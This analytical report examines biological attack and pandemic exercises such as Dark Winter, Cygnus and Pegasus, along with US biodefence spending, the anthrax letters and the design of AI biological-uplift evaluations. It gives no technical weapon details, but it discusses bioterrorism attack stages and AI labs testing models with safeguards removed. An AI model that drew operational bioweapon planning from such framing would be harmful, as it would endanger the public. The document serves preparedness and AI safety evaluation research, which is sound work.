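| Repeated exercises create a lasting sense of emergency (Samimian-Darash) | Emergency departments grow as fast in similar countries that face the same threats but hold few exercises |

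Other claims are interpretations that no survey or archive could refute. When Massumi says that the fear of a disruption is itself a disruption, he is partly choosing how to define the word. Aradau argues that preparedness ultimately protects capitalism, and points to an American intelligence scenario in which a new caliphate has arisen but Amazon still sells books. A critic could say that the scenario's author only wanted the story to sound realistic, and both readings could be right.

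An interpretation can still draw attention to something that others have overlooked, as Anderson's phases do with the missing recovery in Dark Winter.

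## What did governments do after the exercises, and did it add to the danger?

In 1996 and 1997 the United States spent roughly $150 million a year on biodefence. Civilian spending had reached $414 million by fiscal 2001, which ended that September, and the estimate for 2005 was $7.5 billion. The arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg gives these figures in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005) and doubts that the threat justified such an increase.

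The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* lists total funding for each year. The table shows these totals minus the Defense Department's share, leaving roughly the civilian part.

| Fiscal year | Spending outside the Defense Department |
|---|---|
| 2001 | $593 million |
| 2002 | $3,924 million |
| 2003 | $4,551 million |
| 2004 | $5,960 million |
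| 2005 | $8,174 million |
| 2006 | $5,043 million |

The 2001 figure includes $175 million for the Postal Service, which explains most of the difference from Leitenberg's $414 million. The 2005 figure is high mainly because it includes $2.5 billion that Congress had set aside for Project BioShield to spend over several years. Excluding BioShield and the Postal Service, spending was a little over $5 billion a year from 2004 to 2006.

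### Dark Winter or the real attacks?

Dark Winter took place in June 2001. September 11 came less than three months later, and the first anthrax letters a week after that, so we can't tell from the jump in the 2002 budget which of them mattered most. People who worked on the programmes usually cite the attacks. *Emerging Infectious Diseases*, a ten-year review from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, attributes the growth of the institute's biodefence research to September 11 and the letters. Watson and Watson (2017), in *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs*, also say the government's commitment began with those attacks.

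Spending had nearly tripled by fiscal 2001, so some of the growth began too early for Dark Winter to have caused it. Writing from the White House, Richard Clarke reported in *Finding the right balance against bioterrorism* (1999) that President Clinton had launched the first national biodefence effort in 1998, after Iraq's weapons programmes and Aum Shinrikyo had alerted officials to the threat.

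Mary Landrieu wrote in her prepared statement for the October 2001 hearing, recorded by the Senate Committee on Armed Services, that Dark Winter should inform the decisions of Congress and of Tom Ridge, the new homeland security chief. Lakoff reports that Ridge, Cheney and leading members of Congress received briefings on the exercise. These records show that powerful people knew about Dark Winter and took it seriously, but a statement that it should inform decisions is weaker evidence of influence than a decision that an official attributes to it.

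In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Bioterrorism*, Leitenberg (2009) says that Cheney's office drove the Bush administration's emphasis on bioterrorism. He says Cheney was influenced by Dark Winter and by a series of scares in the White House in autumn 2001, which reportedly led Cheney to believe that he might soon be a victim of a biological attack. Those scares might have alarmed him even without the exercise.

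Spending on smallpox vaccine is a better test of the exercise's influence, because neither of the real attacks involved smallpox, while the anthrax letters could explain the spending on antibiotics. In fiscal 2002 the CDC had $512 million for smallpox vaccine, compared with $645 million for all other stockpiled drugs and vaccines, according to CIDRAP's *Proposed 2003 HHS budget includes a 45% boost in bioterrorism-related spending*. But the government had ordered smallpox vaccine before Dark Winter, so the exercise may only have enlarged a purchase that officials wanted to make anyway.

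It probably also led to more exercises. Hamre had told Congress that the country needed many more, and Lakoff notes that RAND used the new federal money to run a nationwide programme of exercises for the CDC.

### The smallpox vaccination campaign

In December 2002 the Bush administration announced that it would vaccinate some 10 million health, emergency, police and military personnel against smallpox. It would then offer the vaccine to the general public in 2004, according to *Chemical or Biological Terrorist Attacks*, a review of hospital preparedness. The first stage was to cover about half a million service members, who had to take part, and about half a million health workers, who could refuse.

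The military vaccinated more than 450,000 people in under six months. Only about 38,000 civilians had volunteered by the end of October 2003, less than a tenth of the target. The campaign then dwindled, and the government never reached the later stages.

Heart problems were one reason. The CDC counted 21 cases of inflammation in or around the heart among the civilian volunteers, or about one in 1,800, and military doctors found dozens more. Officials had not expected this from the records of earlier vaccination in the United States. By late March 2003, three recently vaccinated people had also died of heart attacks. Investigators did not establish that the vaccine caused these deaths, but the CDC told people with heart disease not to get vaccinated.

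Volunteers had been scarce even before the heart cases. Many hospitals declined to take part, and unions objected that nurses injured by the vaccine might get no compensation. Congress did not create a compensation scheme until April. By then American troops had invaded Iraq, which officials had feared might have the smallpox virus, but the troops found none. The Institute of Medicine, which advised the CDC on the campaign, concluded in 2005 that the government had never fully explained the reasons for it. Nobody had given health workers even a rough probability of an attack to weigh against the vaccine's risk, which they could look up.

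The campaign followed one of the recommendations from Dark Winter fairly closely. Sam Nunn had argued in July 2001 that emergency workers needed the vaccine well before any attack, because nobody could expect them to expose themselves and their families without it. But the coming war with Iraq explains the timing at least as well, and it also explains why the administration started with soldiers. Most of the health workers the government wanted to vaccinate did not get the vaccine, even though a real biological attack had happened little more than a year earlier, which suggests that fear of smallpox had not spread very far.

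### Leitenberg's case against the scenarios

Leitenberg thinks that officials and experts made bioterrorism look far easier than it was. In the late 1990s, he writes, they began to use the word "bioterrorism" for both state weapons programmes and terrorist plots. This made it easy to assume that small groups had abilities that only governments had shown.

His main example is Atlantic Storm, the 2005 exercise in which former leaders faced smallpox attacks in several countries. He acknowledges that its designers made a major correction by adopting a cautious rate of spread, but he objects to what they assumed had happened before the attack. In the scenario, a splinter group of al-Qaeda got the virus from a former Soviet weapons facility, hired a former Soviet scientist and worked in a laboratory disguised as a small Austrian brewery. The actual al-Qaeda programme in Afghanistan had relied on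 a man with a bachelor's degree in biology, whom the Malaysian authorities arrested in December 2001. Ken Alibek, who had helped to run the Soviet programme, said that even the Soviet Union had never made smallpox in the form the scenario described.

The designers also wrote that four Western intelligence services had learned of the group's contacts with Soviet weapons scientists. Leitenberg points out that this would have given the services a good chance of stopping the plot. The players could not raise such objections because the organisers did not tell them about these assumptions. Two members of a European advisory panel had suggested pandemic flu instead, which would have avoided the problem, but the organisers declined.

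Tara O'Toole and Randy Larsen, who had helped create the exercise, defended it by citing a secret Pentagon experiment from the late 1990s. O'Toole said that about four people, only one of them with any training in biology, had bought equipment through the internet and produced a harmless look-alike for anthrax. According to Leitenberg, the team had eight to ten members, many with postgraduate degrees, and four or five weapons specialists checked their work for errors. The Pentagon wanted to know whether such a production site could be detected, so it made sure the team succeeded. If Leitenberg is right, the experiment showed very little about what amateurs could do.

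Gerald Epstein, a biosecurity expert, made a better argument to Congress in February 2005. He said that because defences take years to build, planners should care less about what terrorists can do today than about what they will be able to do once the defences are ready. Epstein thought that the spread of biotechnology would inevitably bring biological weapons within their reach. Leitenberg replied that "inevitably" is longer than "several" years. Epstein's reasoning justifies starting early on defences that take a long time to build, but not telling the public that the danger has already arrived, as O'Toole did when she said "The age of Bioterror is now".

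Leitenberg wanted a proper threat assessment before the spending. The Department of Homeland Security finished its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in January 2006, more than four years after the anthrax letters. It ranked 28 biological agents by multiplying the estimated likelihood of an attack by its consequences, across more than a million combinations of variables. Dozens of experts judged the likelihoods themselves. Leitenberg suspects that they had almost no intelligence to use, because few or no terrorist groups were working on such weapons. If so, the calculation only made the experts' guesses look more precise.

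### The al-Zawahiri memo

Leitenberg's most serious charge is that the alarm gave terrorists the idea. His evidence is a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, sent to the group's military chief, Muhammad Atef, on 15 April 1999. The journalist Alan Cullison found it on one of two computers he bought in Kabul after the American invasion, and published it in The Atlantic in 2004. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* quotes from it at length. Al-Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda had learned of biological weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them", through its frequent warnings that such weapons were simple to make from materials that were easy to get.

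The charge needs evidence of this kind, from an attacker's own writings. But al-Zawahiri wrote the message two years before Dark Winter, so he can't have meant that exercise. Leitenberg thinks he meant a television appearance in November 1997 by William Cohen, then the defence secretary. Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. A photograph of Cohen with the sugar was reportedly found in Afghanistan. By April 1999 officials had already held at least one exercise, about an attack on the Mexico-Texas border, but al-Zawahiri referred only to the enemy's concerns in general.

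Other accounts give different origins for al-Qaeda's interest. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, traced its interest in weapons of mass destruction to Aum Shinrikyo's nerve gas attack in 1995. Harmouch (2026) attributes the group's work to a longstanding ambition, and quotes bin Laden calling such weapons a religious duty. The Combating Terrorism Center says that al-Qaeda already had a committee on weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s. These accounts are compatible with the memo, because al-Qaeda could have wanted to kill on a huge scale for its own reasons and still have got the idea of using biological weapons from someone else.

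Leitenberg's 2009 article therefore goes too far in saying that the American discussion "specifically provoked" al-Qaeda's efforts. The memo is good evidence that the alarm influenced which weapon the group tried to make, but weak evidence that al-Qaeda would otherwise have made no such effort. It is also only one man's recollection of where he got an idea.

Al-Qaeda's programme went badly. It began with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, and after several months al-Zawahiri called the early work "wasted effort and money". A Pakistani microbiologist failed to obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax, and al-Qaeda abandoned its unfinished laboratory near Kandahar during the American invasion. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that the work had been more advanced than this, but Leitenberg doubts the commission's evidence. American officials had made the weapons sound easy to produce, which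 may have attracted al-Qaeda to them and led it to underestimate the task.

A widely reported exercise could mislead terrorists in the same way. People who read about Atlantic Storm were told that a small group in a brewery could start a smallpox epidemic, but probably not why specialists thought this absurd. The memo makes it more believable that such publicity could mislead terrorists, but the warning it most likely refers to was a politician's television stunt rather than an exercise.

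### The anthrax letters

The anthrax letters infected 22 people in the autumn of 2001 and killed five of them. In August 2008 the FBI named Bruce Ivins as the person responsible. He had worked for 27 years at the US Army's biodefence institute in Maryland and had killed himself the week before, as prosecutors were preparing to charge him. The FBI suggested in its final summary of the case that Ivins sent the letters because his anthrax vaccine programme was in trouble and an attack would make people want the vaccine.

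The case against Ivins never went to trial. In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council reviewed the FBI's scientific work and found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The genetic tests were consistent with a link to a flask in Ivins's care, but the link was weaker than the government had said. The committee did not review the rest of the investigation and took no position on whether Ivins was guilty. It accepted that the letters contained the Ames strain, which American biodefence laboratories used in their research.

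If the FBI was right, a defensive programme supplied the skills, the material and perhaps the motive for the deadliest biological attack in the country's modern history. That counts seriously against biodefence in general, and it is much stronger evidence of added danger than the memo, because people died. But it has almost no bearing on exercises, because Ivins had been working with anthrax for about twenty years, starting long before Dark Winter, and the FBI's explanation doesn't require him to have heard of that exercise.

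After the attack, many people took the letters as proof that the scenarios' warnings had been right. But those warnings had mostly been about foreign terrorists, whom Leitenberg describes as having little or no scientific competence, and the letters showed only what a trained scientist with a well-equipped laboratory could do. He thinks officials should then have changed where they looked for the danger.

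### More laboratories

The government instead gave many more people access to dangerous pathogens. By 2007 it had spent, allocated or requested about $1.9 billion to improve high-containment laboratories and build at least twenty new ones, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Seven of them were at biosafety level 4, the highest, for work on viruses such as Ebola. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases alone funded two national and nine regional laboratories.

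The Government Accountability Office (GAO) told Congress in 2007 that no federal agency knew how many high-containment laboratories the country had or was responsible for assessing their combined risk. Even government laboratories later made basic mistakes. In 2014 the CDC may have exposed dozens of its own staff to live anthrax, though none fell ill. In 2015 a Defense Department review found that an army laboratory in Utah had been sending out live anthrax for about a decade, believing the samples were dead.

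Each new laboratory adds people who could make a mistake or misuse what they know. But the government also tightened its rules after 2001, requiring registration of dangerous pathogens and background checks on the people who handle them. The total risk fell only if the danger from each worker fell faster than the number of workers rose, and an agency can't work this out if it can't count the laboratories. Foreign Policy's *Biohazard* (2009) is subtitled "Why U.S. Bioterror Research Is More Dangerous Than Bioterrorism". If Ivins sent the letters, the record so far supports that comparison for the United States, where foreign terrorists have killed nobody with germs, though a single large attack by a terrorist group would reverse it.

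If exercises increased the danger, they most plausibly did so through this expansion. They helped make the case for biodefence spending, which paid for the laboratories. Both steps are uncertain, though, because the anthrax letters were a much stronger reason to fund anthrax research than any exercise, and scientists also wanted high-containment laboratories to study natural diseases.

### Could the money have done more elsewhere?

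Defenders of the spending reply that most of it also helped against natural disease. *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (Sell and Watson, 2013) puts total civilian biodefence budgets from 2001 to 2014 at $78.8 billion, including the amount proposed for the last year. Of this, $64.9 billion, or 82 percent, went to programmes that also had other purposes, and $13.9 billion went to programmes solely for biodefence.

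Sell and Watson had an interest in the answer, because their centre had designed Dark Winter before it moved to the University of Pittsburgh's medical system. They also used broad categories. They counted a programme as having other purposes if it served another scientific, health or security goal, so the 82 percent includes the military teams that respond to attacks with weapons of mass destruction. But biodefence was only a secondary aim of some programmes, which might have existed without it, so critics can't treat the whole $78.8 billion as the price of preparing for an imaginary attack.

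Some of the benefits are easy to identify. *Giants on Clay Feet* reports that many of the country's roughly 2,000 public health laboratories bought equipment, hired staff and began genetic typing of bacteria, while the CDC expanded its monitoring of food poisoning. Researchers later used several of the new high-containment laboratories to study the virus that causes COVID-19. Even spending meant only to prepare for an attack sometimes had other benefits. Sell and Watson classify $120 million for work on a safer type of smallpox vaccine as purely biodefence. In 2022 American clinics gave more than a million doses of a vaccine of that type against mpox, formerly called monkeypox.

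Leitenberg points out that supporters of the old American weapons programme also claimed it helped public health, and says a government can always get such side benefits for a fraction of the cost by paying for them directly. He contrasts the roughly $1 billion spent since 2002 on vaccines and drugs against anthrax with shortages of ordinary childhood vaccines. The comparison is a little unfair, because many of those shortages came from manufacturers leaving an unprofitable business. *Avoiding the Plague*, a 2007 assessment by the defence think tank CSBA, found that significant waste had accompanied the rapid increase in spending.

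His argument also assumes that Congress would have voted for the direct spending. Alexander Langmuir had got his disease detectives by warning of germ warfare, and public health officials in 2002 could reasonably have expected something similar. But funding prompted by a scare can be cut when the scare fades, and the laboratories' boom was brief. By 2014 the government was proposing $658 million for state and local health preparedness, 30 percent less than it had spent in 2002. It also wanted to cut the hospital preparedness programme to 46 percent below its 2006 level, while asking for $250 million in new money for Project BioShield.

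## Did the exercises find weaknesses that real epidemics confirmed?

Defenders of exercises say rehearsal exposes weaknesses in time to fix them. COVID-19 is a good test of that claim because Britain and the United States had both rehearsed a pandemic in the four years before it. The 2019 Global Health Security Index, which NTI and Johns Hopkins helped to produce, had also ranked the United States first in the world for preparedness and Britain second. Both then had far more COVID-19 deaths per head than South Korea, which ranked ninth.

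Britain has the fuller public record. The *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, drew on more than 200 witness statements and about 18,000 documents. Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the Inquiry, concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

### Alice, Cygnus and Crimson Contagion

In February 2016 British health officials held Exercise Alice, which simulated an outbreak of MERS, a deadly disease caused by a coronavirus. In the scenario, the outbreak grew from three patients to 50 cases with 650 possible contacts. South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people during a real outbreak the year before, so the participants asked how it had managed. They discussed isolating people at home or in hotels, and listed twelve actions. These included a plan for expanding testing, a briefing paper on South Korea and a comparison of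 quarantine with voluntary self-isolation.

The much larger Exercise Cygnus followed in October 2016. Over three days, more than 950 people rehearsed the response to a flu pandemic that would affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. The exercise report listed 22 lessons and said that Britain's plans and capability were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". One lesson concerned the hospitals' plan to free beds by moving patients into social care, because social care would itself need a great deal of support.

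The American exercise, Crimson Contagion, ran from January to August 2019. In its scenario, travellers brought a new flu virus from China, and the projected American death toll was 586,000. The health department's draft report, which the New York Times published in March 2020, said that agencies were unsure who was in charge and that the country could not make enough masks and other supplies.

| Exercise | Weaknesses exposed | What officials did | What happened in 2020 |
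|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | No plan for expanding tests or for quarantine | Never assigned the twelve actions, and completed only some | Britain had to build mass testing and contact tracing from scratch |
| Cygnus | Too little spare capacity in hospitals and social care | Left 14 of the 22 lessons incomplete as of June 2020 | Hospitals freed beds by discharging patients, many of them untested, into care homes |
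| Crimson Contagion | Unclear leadership and a shortage of equipment | Had about five months between the end of the exercise and the first American case | States bid against each other for masks, and the lead passed from the health department to the emergency management agency |

The exercises did find weaknesses that real epidemics confirmed, but some of these matches are not very impressive. Any severe epidemic will strain hospitals, and a long list of faults is bound to include several that matter later. Exercise Shipshape, held in June 2003 after the first British case of SARS, had already drawn attention to contact tracing, quarantine, border checks, protective equipment, hospital capacity and care homes, so later exercises mostly rediscovered problems that officials could have read about.

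After Cygnus, officials drafted an emergency bill that became the basis of the law Parliament passed in March 2020. They had less success with protective equipment, which came up repeatedly in exercises. The health department's top civil servant told the Inquiry that stocks never ran out nationally, though some places went short. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* (2026) reports that Hallett later criticised the billions wasted on buying protective equipment during the pandemic.

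### The reasonable worst case

The two British exercises resembled the two kinds of outbreak in the government's national risk assessment. For each kind of emergency, officials wrote a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a challenging but plausible version of the event. It had to be likely enough to include in the assessment and representative enough to plan from. Officials did not intend it as a prediction, but a review of the 2009 swine flu pandemic had warned that people might read it as one.

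The worst case in the 2019 assessment was 820,000 deaths for pandemic flu and 200 for any other new infectious disease. Officials took the smaller figure from SARS, even though their expert committee had said that such an outbreak was likely but that it could otherwise give "no estimate of likelihood or impact". The figure made the danger look better understood than it was. In a House of Lords debate reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament (2023), a peer recalled being told that a coronavirus pandemic might kill up to 100 people, but about 211,000 had died by the time of the debate.

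The smaller scenario assumed that basic contact tracing would control the outbreak, while the flu scenario left out countermeasures altogether because officials thought their effects were too hard to predict. Neither scenario gave planners a reason to ask whether Britain could trace and isolate people on the scale of a pandemic, as it needed to in 2020.

The government's only pandemic strategy, written for flu in 2011, said it would almost certainly "not be possible to contain or eradicate a new virus". It assumed that half the population would fall ill and that, without effective treatment, up to 2.5 percent of those would die. In a population of 67 million, that is up to 837,500 deaths. Being prepared therefore meant being able to cope with deaths on this scale rather than preventing them.

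Matt Hancock, the health secretary when COVID-19 arrived, told the Inquiry that this assumption was a bigger mistake than planning for flu. He had inherited the strategy and been responsible for it for eighteen months, so he had an obvious interest in blaming it. But his predecessor agreed that it was a failure, and Christopher Whitty, England's chief medical officer, "half" agreed. Whitty believed officials had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic, but also needed a plan in case they couldn't stop it.

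The two mistakes were probably connected. Flu often passes from one person to the next within two or three days, which leaves little time to trace contacts, so the assumption was easier to defend for flu than for a slower disease. Once planners decided that a flu plan would work for any pandemic, they applied flu's limits to every other virus.

Hallett recommends planning for several scenarios and giving less weight to how likely each one is, since unlikely events can still be disastrous. Her advice on likelihood goes too far, because her own argument that a coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable rests on the recent outbreaks of SARS and MERS, which are evidence of likelihood. Planning also takes staff, and Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning unit, said the unit did not realistically have the capacity to work through multiple pandemic scenarios. Planners could reduce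 the work by choosing a few scenarios that need different responses, such as one disease that spreads slowly enough to contain and one that spreads too fast.

### What the scenarios left out

Cygnus began in the seventh week of its pandemic, after the best chance to contain the virus had passed. The players could learn what happens when hospitals fill up, but not whether earlier action could have prevented it. As in Dark Winter, the starting date determined which decisions the players could rehearse.

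Alice started with the first patients, so questions about testing and quarantine came up, but its simulated outbreak stopped at 50 cases. Hallett found that nobody in the health department or its public health agency had compared the two exercises and asked how to slow a new disease that could cause a pandemic. Before 2020, no exercise anywhere in the United Kingdom had rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown.

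The planners also left out many of the effects a response would have on people's lives. Two experts on health inequality examined material from twelve exercises and found no mention of the particular needs of vulnerable people. The Treasury had no plan for supporting an economy in which most people stayed at home. George Osborne, a former chancellor, said that as far as he knew, no Western finance ministry had one.

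In February 2017, ministers discussing Cygnus came close to correcting the main omission. They agreed that the government should consider asking people outside essential services to stay at home, and should look at "more radical measures" to control transmission. But two months later, the board that officials had set up to do the work produced a plan that included neither proposal.

### Findings that officials ignored or withheld

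A better scenario would not have helped with problems that officials already knew about. The health department began a study of quarantine methods in East Asia, paused it to save staff time, and had not resumed it by 2020. The ministerial committee that discussed Cygnus never met again. The board didn't meet for a year from November 2018, while the government moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

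Those preparations are only part of the explanation, because the board had already missed its early 2018 deadline for finishing its work. Ministers also told the Inquiry that the preparations had helped when COVID-19 came, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff and built up stocks of critical medicines.

Other organisations might have acted on the findings if they had seen them. Only eight of the 42 local resilience forums, which bring together emergency planners from councils, the police and the health service, took part in Cygnus. The Local Government Association obtained the Cygnus report only after another organisation went to court in 2020, and it first heard of Alice in autumn 2022. Its chief executive said that knowing about issues such as quarantine "would have changed what we were doing in our local planning". Private care homes, which would have had to take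 patients from hospitals, could not learn from the Cygnus report either.

These failures need different remedies. Outsiders who challenge a scenario before the exercise may notice what its planners left out, but they can't make a minister act on the report. Publishing the report doesn't fix omissions in the scenario, but it lets councils and care homes start work themselves and makes it harder for a government to quietly abandon its own plans.

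South Korea and Taiwan had learned from actual epidemics. After its MERS outbreak, South Korea created a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly, and used it in January 2020. British officials had rehearsed a MERS outbreak and discussed the Korean response, but never wrote the briefing paper. The countries differ in many other ways, but the contrast suggests that an exercise can teach officials what to do without giving them much reason to do it. Alexander Langmuir made a similar point about germ warfare when he said that only a real attack would change people's minds.

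### Pegasus and Polaris

Hallett criticised governments for concentrating on holding exercises and writing reports instead of carrying out the recommendations, but she still wants more exercises. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* call for a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. They also call for governments to publish the findings of any emergency exercise within three months and an action plan within six, and to bring in "red teams" from outside government to challenge their plans.

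A Dutch experiment suggests why outsiders might help. In two 2024 tabletop exercises on bird flu, biomedical experts and social scientists drafted advice separately, then worked in mixed groups. In *Exploring integrated advice and avian influenza knowledge gaps*, Schreijer (2026) reports that the mixed groups exposed blind spots in each discipline, and that participants argued at length about closing schools. The study does not show that the combined advice would have worked better in a real outbreak.

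Britain held its first exercise of the new kind, Pegasus, on three days in September and October 2025. The three days covered the emergence, containment and mitigation of a new enterovirus from a fictional island (Parallel Parliament, 2025), so participants could rehearse the early weeks that Cygnus had skipped. About 6,000 professionals took part in each phase, a minister told the Lords (Parallel Parliament, *Exercise Pegasus 2025 Debate*, 2026), and the organisers also held 16 focus groups.

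Pegasus still used only one disease. In the statement *Pandemic Preparedness*, health minister Merron (2025) says the lessons will apply to a range of diseases and modes of transmission. Officials had said much the same about the flu strategy, which they summed up as "ready for flu, ready for anything". The claim has more support this time. In March 2026 the UK government (2026) published a strategy that promises plans for all five main routes by which diseases spread, and said it would adapt its respiratory plan for the other four.

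The strategy also reports an early finding from Pegasus that decision-making roles need to be clearer, especially locally. Shipshape had called for clearer roles within central government 22 years earlier. Local planners may have made some progress. According to Parallel Parliament, a Liberal Democrat peer said that Pegasus had left the local forums clearer about their roles, but that they lacked the money to keep the staff they had trained for it.

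The government promised the full report for winter 2026, more than a year after the last of the exercise's three days. Hallett recommended three months. Officials could reply that the exercise was not over, because they had planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for summer 2026. But local planners still have to wait for the details.

Some of the older work is also unfinished. The Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2025), a July progress report, says officials were still developing a pandemic plan for social care, nearly nine years after Cygnus. In November 2026 the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026) called Britain "underprepared" and said most of its resilience plans were out of date because they deal with one emergency at a time. The committee looked at far more than pandemics, but the work that stopped during preparations for leaving the European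 Union is a good example of this problem.

The World Health Organization now runs its own exercise series, Polaris, to test how countries share emergency staff and coordinate their responses. More than 15 countries joined the first two-day exercise in April 2025, according to UTMB's *WHO Brings Countries Together to Test Collective Pandemic Response* (2025). Polaris II, a year later, involved 26 countries and territories and 600 experts, as Emergency Services Ireland's *Simulated Response Exercise Prepares for Tomorrow's Emergencies* reports.

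In a WHO (2025) press release after the first exercise, the head of the WHO's emergencies programme called it a strong signal that "we are collectively more ready than we were". This is weak evidence of improvement, since a first exercise has no earlier result to compare it with. PAHO's *The Region of the Americas continues to strengthen its pandemic response capacity* says the report on Polaris II will make recommendations for each country. Later exercises could provide much better evidence by checking whether countries have followed those recommendations.

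### What a natural pandemic can teach about an attack

COVID-19 confirmed problems that would also matter in a biological attack, as all-hazards planners would have expected. It therefore supports the response lessons of attack exercises such as Dark Winter, including those the organisers wrote into the script.

Real epidemics provide no support for the exercises' assumptions about attackers. Hancock's first briefing as health secretary put the chance of a flu pandemic at 3 percent a year, because there had been three in the twentieth century. With 750,000 deaths in the worst case, that gives an expected toll of up to 22,500 a year, enough to justify heavy spending. Nobody can do the same calculation for a mass biological attack. Hallett writes that another pandemic is a question of "when" rather than "if". Politicians and police advisers have also used that phrase about terrorism, but for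 pandemics it is based on a historical record.

Some problems would arise only in an attack. Terrorists could release a disease in several cities at once or strike again during the response, and the police would need evidence from places that doctors wanted to disinfect. A flu exercise won't show whether officials can handle these problems. In July 2025 a member of the Lords asked which kinds of pandemic Pegasus would cover and how the government was watching for biological threats from hostile states, according to Westminster Brief's *Government Resilience Action Plan*. Officials could answer only the first question with an exercise based on a natural enterovirus.

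Defenders of imaginative scenarios can fairly point out that British officials relied too much on past outbreaks. Event 201 simulated a coronavirus pandemic, and Clade X simulated a disease that spread before people had symptoms. But British officials could have seen the gap in their plans without imagining an exotic virus. They knew about SARS and MERS, and only had to ask what would happen if a similar disease spread further.

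Cygnus also fits poorly with critics' view that rehearsing a catastrophe creates fear and lasting institutions. Hundreds of officials rehearsed a disaster with up to 400,000 deaths, but the main result was a board that later stopped meeting. Critics could answer that a flu pandemic is not an enemy attack and that few people saw the findings, whereas Dark Winter's organisers presented theirs to Congress shortly before a real terrorist attack. This explanation would fit securitization theory, in which a claim about a threat has to persuade an audience.

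Secrecy is likely to be a bigger problem for attack exercises. Hallett recommended publishing findings, with an exception for national security that would cover many of these exercises. Officials have good reason to withhold details of a weapon or of how a plot might succeed, but much less reason to conceal a shortage of hospital beds. If they classify the whole report, the councils and care homes that have to deal with patients may not see it until after an attack.

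## How are tests of AI's biological capabilities built from scenarios?

Researchers who test AI models for biological danger study whether, and by how much, a model makes it easier to plan an attack and try to make the weapon. The Dark Winter exercise skipped that part of the story, and its players never had to work out how the terrorists got smallpox.

Researchers cannot ask people to make a biological weapon with and without AI, so they imagine an attack, divide it into parts and measure performance on something harmless that resembles one of the parts. In an uplift study, they compare how well people do a task with and without an AI model. In a benchmark, they give the model a fixed set of questions or tasks and usually compare its score with that of human experts.

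### From an imagined attacker to a score

The designers begin by choosing an attacker. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and at OpenAI, the company that sells the model makes this choice. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's tests, describes the two attackers that Anthropic uses. One is an individual or group with a basic technical background who wants to make a known chemical or biological weapon. The other is a well-resourced team that wants a new kind of weapon but lacks the extremely specialised expertise to design it. The choice of attacker affects who should take part in the test, because a model that is useless to a professor of virology may still help a student, or the reverse. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, lists separate biology tests for two levels of danger, High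 and Critical.

The designers then divide the attack into stages and decide which to test. In a 2024 trial, OpenAI used five stages, from the first idea to the release of the weapon. An attacker who fails at any stage fails altogether, so the effect of AI on one stage can be a poor guide to its effect on the whole attack. Suppose, for illustration, that a novice has a 50 percent chance of success at each of five stages, and so about a 3 percent chance of completing the attack. If AI raises the chance at every stage to 75 percent, success in a test of any single stage becomes one and a half times as likely, but the chance of completing the attack rises to about 24 percent, nearly eight times as high. If novices cannot complete one of the stages even with AI, however, improvement at the other four does not make the attack any more likely to succeed.

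Most stages are too dangerous to test directly, so test designers choose a substitute, such as a written plan, an exam question or laboratory work on a harmless organism. They have to assume that AI helps with the substitute about as much as it would with the real stage. Specialists can judge whether this assumption is reasonable, but they can't check it by experiment.

In an uplift study, the designers must also decide what the people without AI may use. Anthropic argues that AI should be compared with the most easily accessible alternative, which it takes to be the internet. It also removes the model's safeguards for these trials, so the results apply to an attacker who has found a way around them.

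Finally, someone writes a marking scheme and uses it to score the response. If the response is a plan that nobody will carry out, the score is an expert opinion about whether the plan would work.

### Scoring plans

The early studies scored written plans. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) brought back the enemy team from RAND's Cold War games. Experts played malicious nonstate actors and planned a hypothetical attack, some with only the internet and others with an AI model as well, according to RAND's *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024). The certification company AI CERTs reports that there were four scenarios, that each team had up to 80 hours, and that the teams with AI used one of two models. It also reports that plans made with AI scored 0.22 points lower on average on the judges' nine-point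 scale, a difference that was not statistically significant.

RAND recruited fifteen teams of three. Four scenarios and three sets of tools make twelve combinations, so there was little more than one team for each, and a single unusually good team could have changed the result. *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs* quotes the researchers' acknowledgement that the method was sensitive to who was on each team.

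OpenAI ran its trial at about the same time and recruited both biology experts and students. Some had only the internet, and others could also use GPT-4, the company's best model at the time. OpenAI scored their answers for each of the five stages on accuracy, completeness, innovation, time taken and how difficult the participants found the work. GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) and said it was too small to be conclusive.

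Readers easily mistake a small effect that researchers can't confirm for no effect. For example, the forum post that quotes OpenAI's accuracy figures is titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Walsh (2024) warned against treating either study as conclusive.

In OpenAI's trial, the experts gained more than three times as much from GPT-4 as the students did. If that difference was real, GPT-4 was more useful to experts than to the amateurs described in many of the warnings. This may be because experts can recognise a wrong answer and know what to ask next.

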